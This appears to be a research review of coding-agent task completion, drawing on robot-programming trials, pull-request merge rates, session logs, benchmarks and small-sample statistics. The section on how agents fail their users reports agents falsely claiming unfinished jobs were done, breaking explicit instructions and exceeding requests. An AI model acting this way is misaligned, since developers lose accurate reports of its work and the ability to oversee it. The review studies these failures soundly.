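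| | Day 1, agent | Day 1, no agent | Day 2, agent | Day 2, no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as required (1–5) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Follows standards (1–5) | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Readable (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Solutions without violations | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 7 |
| Violations per solution | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Fares and Herbold report that the agent came closer to hand-written work on standards and readability on the second day. The readability gap shrank from 0.9 to about 0.3. For standards, they give a second-day average of 2.3 without the agent, but the individual ratings average 2.6. If 2.6 is used, the gap in standards barely changed.

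The team lead was the only rater and knew which solutions came from the agent, so he may have marked the agent's work harshly or generously. He also rated unfinished work, so the low scores partly repeat the finding that people ran out of time.

The checker showed that the agent's code improved, with more than half of the solutions free of violations on the second day. The hand-written code got worse, though one person's path reversal accounted for 8 of its 15 violations. All three solutions to that task, with and without the agent, contained wrong movements, so the second day's version of the task may have misled everyone.

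### Asking the agent to add a comma

According to Fares and Herbold, the agent's first answer was often a good starting point, but later changes caused problems. The engineers asked the agent to make every change, even adding or removing a comma, and it responded by rewriting large parts of the code, sometimes whole modules. Conversations grew very long, and towards the end the agent made things up and departed from earlier versions that had been correct.

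The risk grows with each rewrite. If, hypothetically, each one had a 5% chance of breaking something that worked, ten rewrites would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of breaking at least one thing. An engineer can type a comma in a second or two without that risk.

The number of requests doesn't explain the failures by itself. Engineers sent an average of 12 requests per trajectory task, the most of any kind, and usually finished. In Kumar and colleagues' study of developers using the Cursor agent, resolved issues also took more requests than unresolved ones (10.3 against 7.1). The content of the requests seems to matter more. In the same study, developers resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent something they knew about the code, and 2 of the 7 where they only passed on the issue description or error messages. The AKE engineers didn't show the agent reference code from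 their projects, although they normally work by adapting old code.

For the first day, Fares and Herbold wrote three "skills" (stored instructions that the agent follows when the user calls them up) for renaming, shifting positions and reversing movements. The engineers were used to chatbots and treated the agent like one. They used only one of the skills, and only once.

For the second day, the researchers set up the agent to receive the RAPID manual, the task descriptions and a set of coding rules automatically. The engineers had complained mostly about the agent's errors on the first day, and on the second they complained mostly about the difficulty of explaining the task to it. But they still delegated the trivial edits, and the long conversations still went wrong.

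### The model, the language and the missing simulator

Fares and Herbold had expected better results because an older model had done well on single edits to AKE's code. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (Fares and Herbold, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B changed details of a movement routine correctly about 99% of the time, added a shifted position correctly about 91% of the time when given several tries, and reversed a routine correctly 77–83% of the time. Yet in the three tasks built on those edits (refactoring, stacking and path reversal), engineers finished 0 of 11 attempts with the agent and 7 of 10 without it.

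This is partly because mistakes accumulate, as in Wu and colleagues' multi-step assignments. The path task had three routines to reverse, so with an 80% success rate on each, the chance of getting all three right is 51%. Even at 99% per rename, a refactoring task with 40 renames would be fully correct only 67% of the time. The earlier study also used the simplest routines and carefully worded prompts with examples, whereas the engineers had to write their own requests and combine the pieces.

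RAPID itself caused problems because companies keep their robot programs secret, so models have had little RAPID code to learn from. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write five RAPID programs without manuals. Only one passed a check of its content, and the others contained mistakes such as invented instructions. But giving the AKE agent the manual didn't raise completion, and engineers finished most of the trajectory tasks, which are also in RAPID. So the model's unfamiliarity with RAPID probably explains more of the violations than of the unfinished tasks.

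The missing simulator may have mattered more. Zhou and colleagues connected a model to RobotStudio so it could run its programs and read the results. One program released 100 mm boxes correctly from a suction cup but failed with 200 mm boxes because it used the same release height, which was 60 mm below the top of the taller box. The code was valid and the arm could reach every position, so checking the code without running it wouldn't have caught the error. With feedback from the simulator, the model built two 14-box pyramids. One worked on the first attempt, but the other needed repeated corrections because the arm couldn't reach some positions and then turned its wrist too far.

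This result suggests that the agent at AKE did badly on stacking because it had to work out the positions without ever finding out where the batteries ended up. GPT-OSS 120B can't read images, but it could have used most of what Zhou and colleagues sent back, which was text and numbers such as joint angles and box positions. The result doesn't show that an agent with a simulator beats an engineer, because no engineers attempted the same pyramids by hand and people had prepared the simulated factory in advance.

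The model was also weak for 2026. In *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-OSS 120B scores 12 on a general index of ability and Claude Opus 5 scores 51. Artificial Analysis scored several other downloadable models between 36 and 42 in September 2026, so being free to download doesn't explain the whole gap. But AKE had only one H100 processor, which is enough to run GPT-OSS 120B, while a model like Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, needs many. Fares and Herbold informally tried four other small models and found none better.

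A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes when rewriting a module and stay on task for longer. The experiment doesn't show how many more tasks the engineers would have finished with a stronger model or with an agent that could use the simulator, because it tested neither. Its results apply best to firms like AKE, with confidential code, modest hardware and engineers who are already quick at the job.

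### Experience with robots and experience with AI

Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots. The individual results, counted from their published times, are less clear:

| Engineer | Years with RobotStudio | Earlier AI use | Finished with agent | Finished without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 14 | Weekly | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
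| D2 | 7.5 | Almost daily | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| D3 | 7 | A few times a month | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| D4 | 10 | Rarely or never | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

D2 used AI most and finished the most tasks with the agent, but also finished the most without it, so D2 may just be fast. D4 is better evidence for the claim, having finished four tasks by hand and none with the agent. D4 took 23 minutes to write one set of trajectories by hand but hadn't finished after 45 minutes with the agent. With only four people, the effect of AI experience can't be separated from their other differences.

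Other evidence that people need to learn to use agents is suggestive at best. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the three developers who had used Cursor before resolved 3 of 4 issues, and the rest resolved 13 of 25. In METR's 2025 trial, AI sped up the one developer who reported more than 50 hours with Cursor, and the software developer Simon Willison attributed the overall slowdown mainly to participants still learning a new tool. However, *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) recounts that a second developer, who had been slower with AI, was later found to have had over 100 hours of experience. Including that person cuts the estimated speed-up for experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

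Larger datasets show a small advantage for experienced users. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate 3 to 5 percentage points higher than newer users. However, Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months. Knowing the subject also helps. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the task. This is some evidence against the idea that robotics experience matters little, but more work per instruction doesn't necessarily mean more finished tasks.

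Training might shorten the learning period. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports that 27 people rated their own skill with Claude Code at 2.97 out of 5 before a course and 3.81 after it. These ratings measure confidence, not task completion.

The engineers at AKE were free to use the agent in their daily work for eight weeks, but the completion rate didn't rise. The best sign of progress was D2's second set of trajectories, which took 15 minutes and eight requests with the agent, compared with 18 minutes for the first set by hand. Fares and Herbold recommend starting with repetitive work of this kind and training people to recognise when to edit the code themselves or start a new conversation. Among the three engineers who came on both days, average agreement that they wanted to use AI in their work rose from 4.0 out of 5 on the first day to 4.33 on the second, even though they had finished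 only one task with the agent that day.

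## What coding agents finish by themselves, by kind of task

The AKE experiment covered 21 attempts with an agent. Public records cover hundreds of thousands, because an agent working on an open-source project usually leaves a pull request and a record of whether the maintainers merged or rejected it. That is enough data to compare kinds of task, unlike in most experiments with human participants.

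These records have no control group. Even if maintainers merge two thirds of the features that agents write, nobody knows how many of those features people would have finished without AI. Developers also choose which tasks to give agents, and probably keep the ones they expect an agent to get wrong.

### How often maintainers merge agents' work

Most of this research uses a dataset called AIDev. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for traces that five agents leave, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author or a branch name beginning with "codex/" (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). By 22 June 2025 they had found 456,535 pull requests, 90% of them from OpenAI's Codex agent, which had come out only five weeks earlier. A later release contains 932,791 pull requests (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026).

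Merge rates vary a lot with the kind of change. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives these figures for all agents together:

| Kind of change | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

For bug fixes, the rate depends heavily on the agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports rates from 42% to 82% across five agents. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 3,225 bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude, of which 1,497 (46%) were closed without being merged. That count leaves out Codex, which has some of the highest merge rates, so the 46% overstates how often bug fixes by agents as a whole went unmerged.

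The best evidence on tests comes from *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). The researchers used software to sort 9,428 agent pull requests, all closed by November 2025, from 489 Python projects into 24 topics. The most common topics were documentation, dependency updates (moving to newer versions of outside code) and tests. They also divided each project's history with agents into four equal periods. Maintainers merged more than 80% of documentation and dependency updates in most periods, and roughly 60–80% of pull requests that added new functions. Tests began with one of the highest merge rates, but that rate fell sharply. By the last period, the rates for many topics had converged on 60–75%.

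Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that tests became harder to validate as the projects grew. Developers might also have asked for the easy tests first. The analysis has no separate rate for bug fixes because none of its 24 topics is bug fixing.

Kinds of task don't rank in the same order everywhere. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026), bug fixes on Android had one of the highest acceptance rates (75%), above features, while on iOS the kind of task made no significant difference to acceptance.

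Maintainers usually merge a higher share of human pull requests than of agents' pull requests. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, they merged 84–86% of human pull requests in each period, while the counts for agents give 77% overall. But the human pull requests were for different tasks, and some probably contained AI-written code, since an agent's work counts as human if a developer submits it without identifiable traces of the agent.

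*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Watanabe and colleagues that compared pull requests from the same people and projects. Maintainers merged those made with Claude Code less often than those made without an agent. The gap may be small in practice. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 83.8% for Claude Code pull requests, and maintainers merged most of those without asking for revisions, about as often as they did for human ones.

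### Why a merge isn't the same as a finished task

Some projects merge almost everything, and an agent that is popular in those projects will look good. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for this with a statistical model that estimates each agent's merge rate in a typical project:

| Agent | Merged | Raw merge rate | Estimate for a typical project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5,451 of 6,057 | 90% | 74% |
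| Claude Code | 166 of 219 | 76% | 84% |
| Copilot | 874 of 1,259 | 69% | 60% |
| Cursor | 291 of 541 | 54% | 64% |
| Devin | 512 of 1,355 | 38% | 43% |

Codex drops from first place to second after the adjustment, which suggests that much of its raw lead came from where people used it. The adjusted difference between Claude Code and Codex could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

The model doesn't adjust for the kind of task, which can have a similar effect. Two equally good agents might each get 82% of their documentation and 66% of their features merged. If the first agent's work is four fifths documentation and the second's is four fifths features, their overall rates will be 79% and 69%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports almost the same gap between Codex (77.9%) and Copilot (68.0%), though that doesn't prove the mix of tasks caused it.

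*A Task-Level Evaluation* reports an overall rate of 45% for Copilot, compared with 68% in the other study. The two studies may have used different projects, or one may have counted pull requests still awaiting a decision as failures. The rate also depends on when the pull request is opened. If the agent opens it at the start of a job, all failures are recorded, but a developer who checks the result first can discard bad work without opening one.

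Maintainers also reject work for reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites Ehsani and colleagues' analysis of rejected agent pull requests. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. Only failing builds or tests clearly mean that the agent failed at the task.

Errors in the other direction are harder to spot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* acknowledges that documentation may have a high merge rate because reviewers check it less carefully. Review also varies between agents, from an average of 1.39 reviews per Codex pull request to 4.94 for Copilot. Copilot's work may have needed more correction or gone to stricter projects.

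Mazloomzadeh and colleagues checked whether merged pull requests had introduced bugs, comparing 2,275 from agents with 2,275 from humans in the same projects and periods. They searched for later changes described with words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the pull requests that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to have introduced a bug in all four periods, but the difference was significant only in the last.

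This is encouraging, but the two samples weren't matched by kind of task, and documentation, the agents' most common task, rarely introduces bugs. The method also misses bugs that nobody has noticed, as does a count of reverts.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

Pull requests show only the end of the process. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) records the earlier steps in almost 18,000 agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sessions date from January to September 2026 and come from more than 700 projects. About 69% of them used Claude Code.

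Baumann and colleagues compared each line an agent wrote with the code the developer finally saved, and found that 59.4% of agent-written code survived. Developers deleted most of the rest, and the agents rewrote some of it. The survival rate was 44.3% in the dataset's first release in April. Better models may explain part of the rise, but the number of projects also more than tripled between releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

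The 59.4% survival rate measures how much of the agents' code developers kept, not how many tasks the agents finished. A developer can throw away two drafts and get exactly what they wanted from the third, or keep every line of a program that doesn't work. When agents wrote virtually all of the saved code, developers kept more of it (65%), but a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could reflect better code or less careful checking.

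The closest measure to a completion rate in these data is a score from 0 to 100 that an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave each session. The average score was 73, and 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents generally do what users ask. But 50 is a low threshold, because under the scoring instructions a session in the 50–69 range has at least one important part unfinished or a known defect.

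Some failures are also missing, because a session whose output the developer abandons completely is never published. Nobody knows how often this happens, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions ended this way and scored zero, the average would fall from 73 to 59.

### How often developers correct an agent, and for what

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts. This is not a failure rate, because it includes users who changed their minds. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as pushback even if the agent did what the user had asked for. The AI model that labelled the prompts also disagreed with human labellers about a fifth of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

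Developers corrected the agent more often when they asked it to write or change code than when they asked it to explain or test code. Corrections were particularly common for work on user interfaces, at 74% of prompts. This may be because interfaces are harder to specify in advance, since people often know what they want a screen to look like only when they see the wrong version. It could also be because mistakes on a screen are easier to notice than mistakes in an explanation. The data can't distinguish between these two reasons, so it's risky to conclude that agents are better at explaining code.

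Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release, so the two studies aren't fully independent. An AI model searched the logs for places where a developer objected to something the agent had done. After a second check, 16,118 such episodes remained, and each could have more than one label:

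| What went wrong | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
| Gave a false report of its own work | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | 23% | 8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% | 13% | 9% |
| Did more than the developer asked for | 10% | 12% | 8% |
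| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code ranks only fourth. The false reports matter most for measuring completion because in some of them, the agent said a job was finished when the developer could immediately see that it wasn't. A study that counts a task as complete when the agent stops and reports success would include these unfinished jobs.

Tang and colleagues don't break these problems down by kind of task. Misdiagnosis sounds like a debugging problem, and in one of their examples, an agent blamed stored data for a build failure when the fault was in a particular file. But we don't know how many sessions involved debugging, so we can't calculate how often misdiagnosis happens in those sessions.

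Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. Agents corrected themselves in 3%. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that safety depends on developers watching closely. I'd be careful with that comparison, because the study counts an episode only if the developer objected, so it misses mistakes that agents noticed and fixed before the developer reacted.

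Problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Among the remaining problems, the share involving faulty code or misdiagnosis also fell, while the share involving violated instructions or false reports rose. This would be consistent with models improving faster at programming than at following instructions. In SWE-chat, by contrast, the share of prompts with pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Developers may have given better agents harder work.

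### The best models in late 2026

Benchmarks test every model on the same standard set of tasks, which avoids the problem of who chose the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. On Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line jobs, MindStudio, a software vendor, reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

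A model can be the best overall without being the best at programming. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Fable 5.1 scores 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. On the software engineering part, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall across eleven fields but did badly at software engineering.

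None of these scores separates bug fixes from tests or documentation. The most recent test-writing figure for an individual model is Leith's 96.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at catching restored bugs, and that model is already well behind the best. Merge rates from 2025 are still the main evidence on documentation.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. A month later, Hong tested six models, and none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

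Few of those tasks are ordinary programming, so the scores can't be applied to coding, but they show that a model can do most of a job without finishing it. If a report is two thirds right, somebody still has to find and fix the rest, and an employer might reasonably count it as unfinished.

### What this means for the older experiments

The human experiments used much weaker models: GPT-4o at SAP, GPT-4o mini for the bug fixes checked by a proof tool, and GPT-4.1 for the web game. How much that matters depends on whether people failed because of the model or the tool around it. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 real bugs from Python projects. The agents combined 14 models with 8 frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Agents with the same model succeeded on much the same bugs even in different frameworks,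 and there was far less agreement between agents that shared a framework but not a model.

In one case, GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet tried to fix the same one-line bug using the same framework. Both took about the same number of steps. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it. GPT-4 found the right file but made a long series of edits, 28 of which contained syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

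That makes results like Huang and colleagues' badly dated. Most tasks in the human experiments were also short, taking from about six minutes to an hour or two. Baumann and colleagues cite an estimate from METR that by early 2026 agents could do about half of the coding tasks that take a person 12 hours. A current agent could probably do most of the SAP exercises by itself, and if the experiment were repeated today, nearly everyone with AI might finish.

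Short tasks aren't always easy, though. All 19 agents failed to fix the same twelve of the 500 bugs, even though each correct fix changed at most eight lines and human experts had judged that it would take under an hour. One bug was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib temporarily doubles a chart's resolution, and the bug made it save the doubled value. Each time someone saved and reopened the chart, the resolution doubled again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The fix takes three lines, but finding it requires knowing that Matplotlib keeps the original value somewhere else. The best agents found the right file for all twelve bugs but still got the fixes wrong. Those agents date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have fixed some of these bugs.

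The programmers Kaufman and colleagues studied were poor at spotting wrong checks written by AI. Findings like this, about people, should stay valid longer than findings about models. The AKE engineers' trouble explaining a task also seems common, since misread requests were the second most frequent problem in Tang and colleagues' data.

An agent's own success rate also doesn't give the success rate of a developer working with it. Suppose a developer finishes 70% of a set of tasks alone and an agent finishes 80%. If the developer recognises every failure and has time to redo it by hand, and the two fail independently, together they finish 94% (1 − 0.3 × 0.2). If the developer can only do tasks that the agent can also do, together they finish 80%. A developer who accepts everything because they can't tell good solutions from bad ones also gets 80% right, but believes it is 100%. A developer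 who wastes an hour trying to get the agent to fix its work before starting again by hand could finish fewer than the 70% they would have managed alone.

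## What such small samples can and cannot show

The robot programming experiment had four participants, the SAP analysis had 21 and the experiment with the proof tool had 25. According to *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026), software engineering experiments typically have 10 to 30 participants. *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) cites a review of 103 papers on experiments from 1993 to 2002, which found that the experiments' statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size) was well below the accepted standard. Samples this small can reveal a very large effect on completion but will usually miss a moderate one.

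### Why completion needs more participants than speed

A completion rate counts only whether developers finished each task. With a 30-minute limit, a developer who needed 31 minutes counts the same as one who needed three hours, so the rate leaves out much of the information that timing them would provide.

Suppose completion times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and a tool cuts the average from 49.5 minutes to 43.2. With a one-hour limit, the completion rate rises from 70% to 80%. If researchers let everyone finish and compared average times, they would need about 156 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they recorded only who finished within the hour, they would need about 290 per group.

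Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, examined trials of treatments for bone injuries. Among trials with 50 patients or fewer, 37% of those that measured a quantity, such as healing time, had at least 80% power, compared with 19% of those that recorded a yes-or-no outcome. Some measurements need very few people. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured the reaction times of 20 people as they read code with and without AI, and calculated that this sample gave 80% power to detect a change of 5.9%. Each person can supply many reaction times in a session, but only one yes-or-no result per task.

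The figure of 290 comes from a simplified version of a formula that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of independent tasks per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a rise from 70% to 80%, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, so detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 tasks per group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% takes 36.

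The formula can also be used to estimate the smallest rise in completion rate that a study is likely to detect. With 20 people per group and a completion rate of 50% without the tool, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly 37 percentage points, or nearly 40 by the full formula. If the true rates were 70% and 80%, a study of that size would have about an 11% chance of detecting the difference.

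Tasks that almost everyone finishes leave little room for improvement, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when almost nobody finishes. The table shows how many people a study would need to detect a tool that doubles the odds of finishing:

| Finished without the tool | Finished with the tool | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 510 |
| 50% | 67% | 130 |
| 70% | 82% | 180 |
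| 90% | 95% | 490 |

In *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025), participants could start the second task only if their code passed 121 of the first task's 128 tests. Most never passed that many, so the experiment couldn't show how they would have done on the second task.

A trial run can catch such problems early. In the pilot for *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), the first participant spent about two and a half hours on an assignment meant to take two, so the researchers removed one of its five parts. They also calculated the sample size in advance, arriving at 159 people in three groups. That is large for this field, but with 53 people per group and a yes-or-no outcome, they could reliably detect a rise from 50% only if it reached about 75%.

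### Fisher's exact test

Researchers often use Fisher's exact test for small samples. It calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, given the same group sizes and total number of successes. *Operating with Data* suggests it for studies with fewer than 100 people or a count of zero, and Wu and colleagues' Python assignment met both conditions.

Eight of the 39 participants got every Python step right, and all eight were among the 31 who used AI. If AI made no difference, so that the same eight would have succeeded in either group, the chance that all eight would be AI users is the same as for eight people picked at random from the 39. That chance is 31/39 × 30/38 × … × 24/32, or about 0.13.

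This is a one-sided p-value, which includes only results that favour AI. The two-sided value, which also includes equally unlikely results in the other direction, is 0.17. So the difference between 8 of 31 and 0 of 8 could easily be due to chance. The group without AI was so small that, even though nobody in it succeeded, 12 of the 31 AI users would have had to succeed to bring even the one-sided value below 0.05.

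The result for completing the last step is much clearer, at 22 of 31 with AI and 0 of 8 without. If AI made no difference, the chance that all eight people without it would be among the 17 who didn't complete the step is 17/39 × 16/38 × … × 10/32, or about 0.0004. On the Java assignment, the one-sided p-values are 0.13 for completing the last step and 0.70 for getting everything right.

Even a p-value of 0.0004 doesn't show that AI caused the difference. The calculation assumes that people were assigned to groups at random, but Wu and colleagues grouped them by how much they already used AI. A larger sample would shrink the p-value without removing the bias from this grouping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends assigning people to groups at random and studying both groups at the same time. The testing experiment that used a comparison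 group from 2011 did neither.

In small samples, one person's outcome can determine whether a result is statistically significant. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* shows that with two groups of ten and a yes/no outcome, only a few p-values are possible. If 5 of 10 people finish a task without a tool and 9 of 10 finish with it, the two-sided p-value is 0.14. If the tenth person using the tool also finishes, it drops to 0.03.

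Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true completion rates are 70% without the tool and 80% with it, and 14 of 20 people finish without it, as expected. If 19 of 20 finish with it, the difference still isn't significant (p = 0.09). It becomes significant only if all 20 finish (p = 0.02), and the study would report a gain of 30 points, three times the true one. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) warns that a very low p-value doesn't make up for a small sample, because underpowered studies overestimate effects and produce a higher share of false positives.

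### Several tasks from the same person

Fisher's exact test also assumes that each result is independent of the others. In Fares and Herbold's experiment, four engineers made 42 attempts, finishing 4 of 21 tasks with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.004 if each attempt is treated as coming from a different person. But an engineer who explains tasks badly to the agent will probably do so every time, so six failures by one person are weaker evidence than one failure each by six people.

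Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. To draw conclusions about people in general, researchers should base the sample size on the number of people, not the number of measurements.

A sign test uses only whether each person did better or worse with the tool. All four engineers finished a smaller share of their tasks with the agent. If the agent made no difference and there were no ties, each engineer would have an even chance of doing better or worse. The chance that all four would do better or all four would do worse is then 2 × (½)⁴, or 0.125. That is the lowest p-value this test can give with four people. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six people with results in the same direction.

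The sign test is crude because it ignores the size of the differences. Matching each engineer's two attempts at the same kind of task doesn't make up for having so few engineers. All nine pairs with different outcomes favour working without the agent, so a sign test on them again gives a p-value of 0.004, but they come from just three engineers. Fares and Herbold call their work a case study and say it doesn't support statistical generalisation. Their study is good evidence about how these engineers did with this agent, but much weaker evidence about other engineers.

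With more participants, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which includes a term for each person. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues did this at SAP, and Frattini and colleagues cite advice to analyse crossover experiments this way.

Giving each person more tasks adds less information than recruiting more people. Suppose 20 people in each group do six tasks each, giving 120 results per group. If the correlation between any two results from the same person is 0.2, the standard adjustment divides 120 by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2, which is 2. The 120 results then provide only as much information as 60 independent ones.

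### Comparing kinds of task

A study that runs six independent tests at the 5% threshold, one for each kind of task, has a 26% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁶). Makin and Orban de Xivry describe an extreme case in which a brain scan of a dead salmon showed "active" regions until the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

At SAP, correcting for all 15 possible pairs of task raised the p-value for documentation against coding from 0.014, which looks significant, to 0.14.

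As with chat and in-code suggestions at SAP, a significant result for one kind of task and a non-significant one for another don't show that the effects differ. Suppose 40 people work with AI and 40 without it on each kind of task. AI raises the completion rate from 50% to 75% for debugging and from 60% to 80% for coding. A standard test gives p = 0.02 for debugging and p = 0.051 for coding, so only the debugging result is significant. But the gains differ by 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −23 to +33, so AI could easily help more with coding than with debugging.

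Comparing two gains takes far more data than measuring one. If AI raised completion from 70% to 80% for debugging and left it at 70% for coding, a study would need about 620 people in each of the four combinations (debugging or coding, with or without AI) to have 80% power to detect the difference between the gains. That is nearly 2,500 results, compared with 580 to detect the debugging gain alone.

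Comparing results from separate studies is less reliable still, because the studies also differ in their participants, models, time limits and definitions of "finished". The gain in the testing experiment and the loss in the debugging experiment with the proof tool don't show that AI is better for testing than for debugging, because the testing involved a familiar kind of library, while the debugging involved a weak model and a little-used language.

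Results can differ widely even within one course. *Harnessing Hype to Teach Empirical Thinking* (2026) describes two small class experiments. On one task, the completion rate was 71% without AI and 50% with it. On the other, it was 13% without AI and 60% with it. Either task alone would have given a misleading picture of how AI affected the class.

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it. Borg and colleagues therefore treat their non-significant results as evidence against large effects only.

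Halsey recommends other methods, including equivalence tests. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say 10 percentage points. They conclude that the tool makes no important difference only if the confidence interval, usually a 90% one, lies entirely between −10 and +10. The early Copilot trial with 95 programmers falls far short of this standard, since its 95% interval for the difference in completion rates ran from −11 to +25. If 70% of people would complete the task with or without the tool, an equivalence test would need about 360 people per group for 80% power, more than the 290 needed to detect a 10-point gain.

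Another option is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a stated alternative. It can favour either one, but with very small samples it often favours neither by much.

### A study that would answer the question

A better study would give each developer one coding, one debugging, one testing and one documentation task. For each kind of task, the researchers would randomly choose half of the developers to use AI. Each result for a given kind of task would then come from a different developer, and most developers would use AI for at least one task.

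Testing four kinds of task requires a stricter significance threshold of 1.25%, which is 5% divided by four. This raises the sample needed to detect a rise from 70% to 80% from 290 per group to about 410, so the study would need about 820 developers and 3,280 tasks. At an hour per task and the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial, paying the developers would cost about $164,000. Even then, the study could detect a difference in gains between two kinds of task only if it was about 12 percentage points or more.

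Each kind of work should include many different tasks, perhaps 20, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual bug. A pilot should remove the tasks that nearly everyone or nobody finishes. Letting developers continue after time runs out would show whether AI helped them finish tasks they otherwise couldn't or only finish them sooner.

Checks for correctness should be hidden from participants. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten developers building parts of a web application with Copilot could run the tests at any time but couldn't see the test code. This makes it harder to write code just to pass the tests, though repeated runs still provide feedback that a developer might not have at work. A separate set of tests, run only after submission, would avoid giving that feedback. For documentation, the check could be whether another developer can use it to make a working change. When people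 judge the results, Bhandari and colleagues recommend that the judges not know which treatment each participant received.

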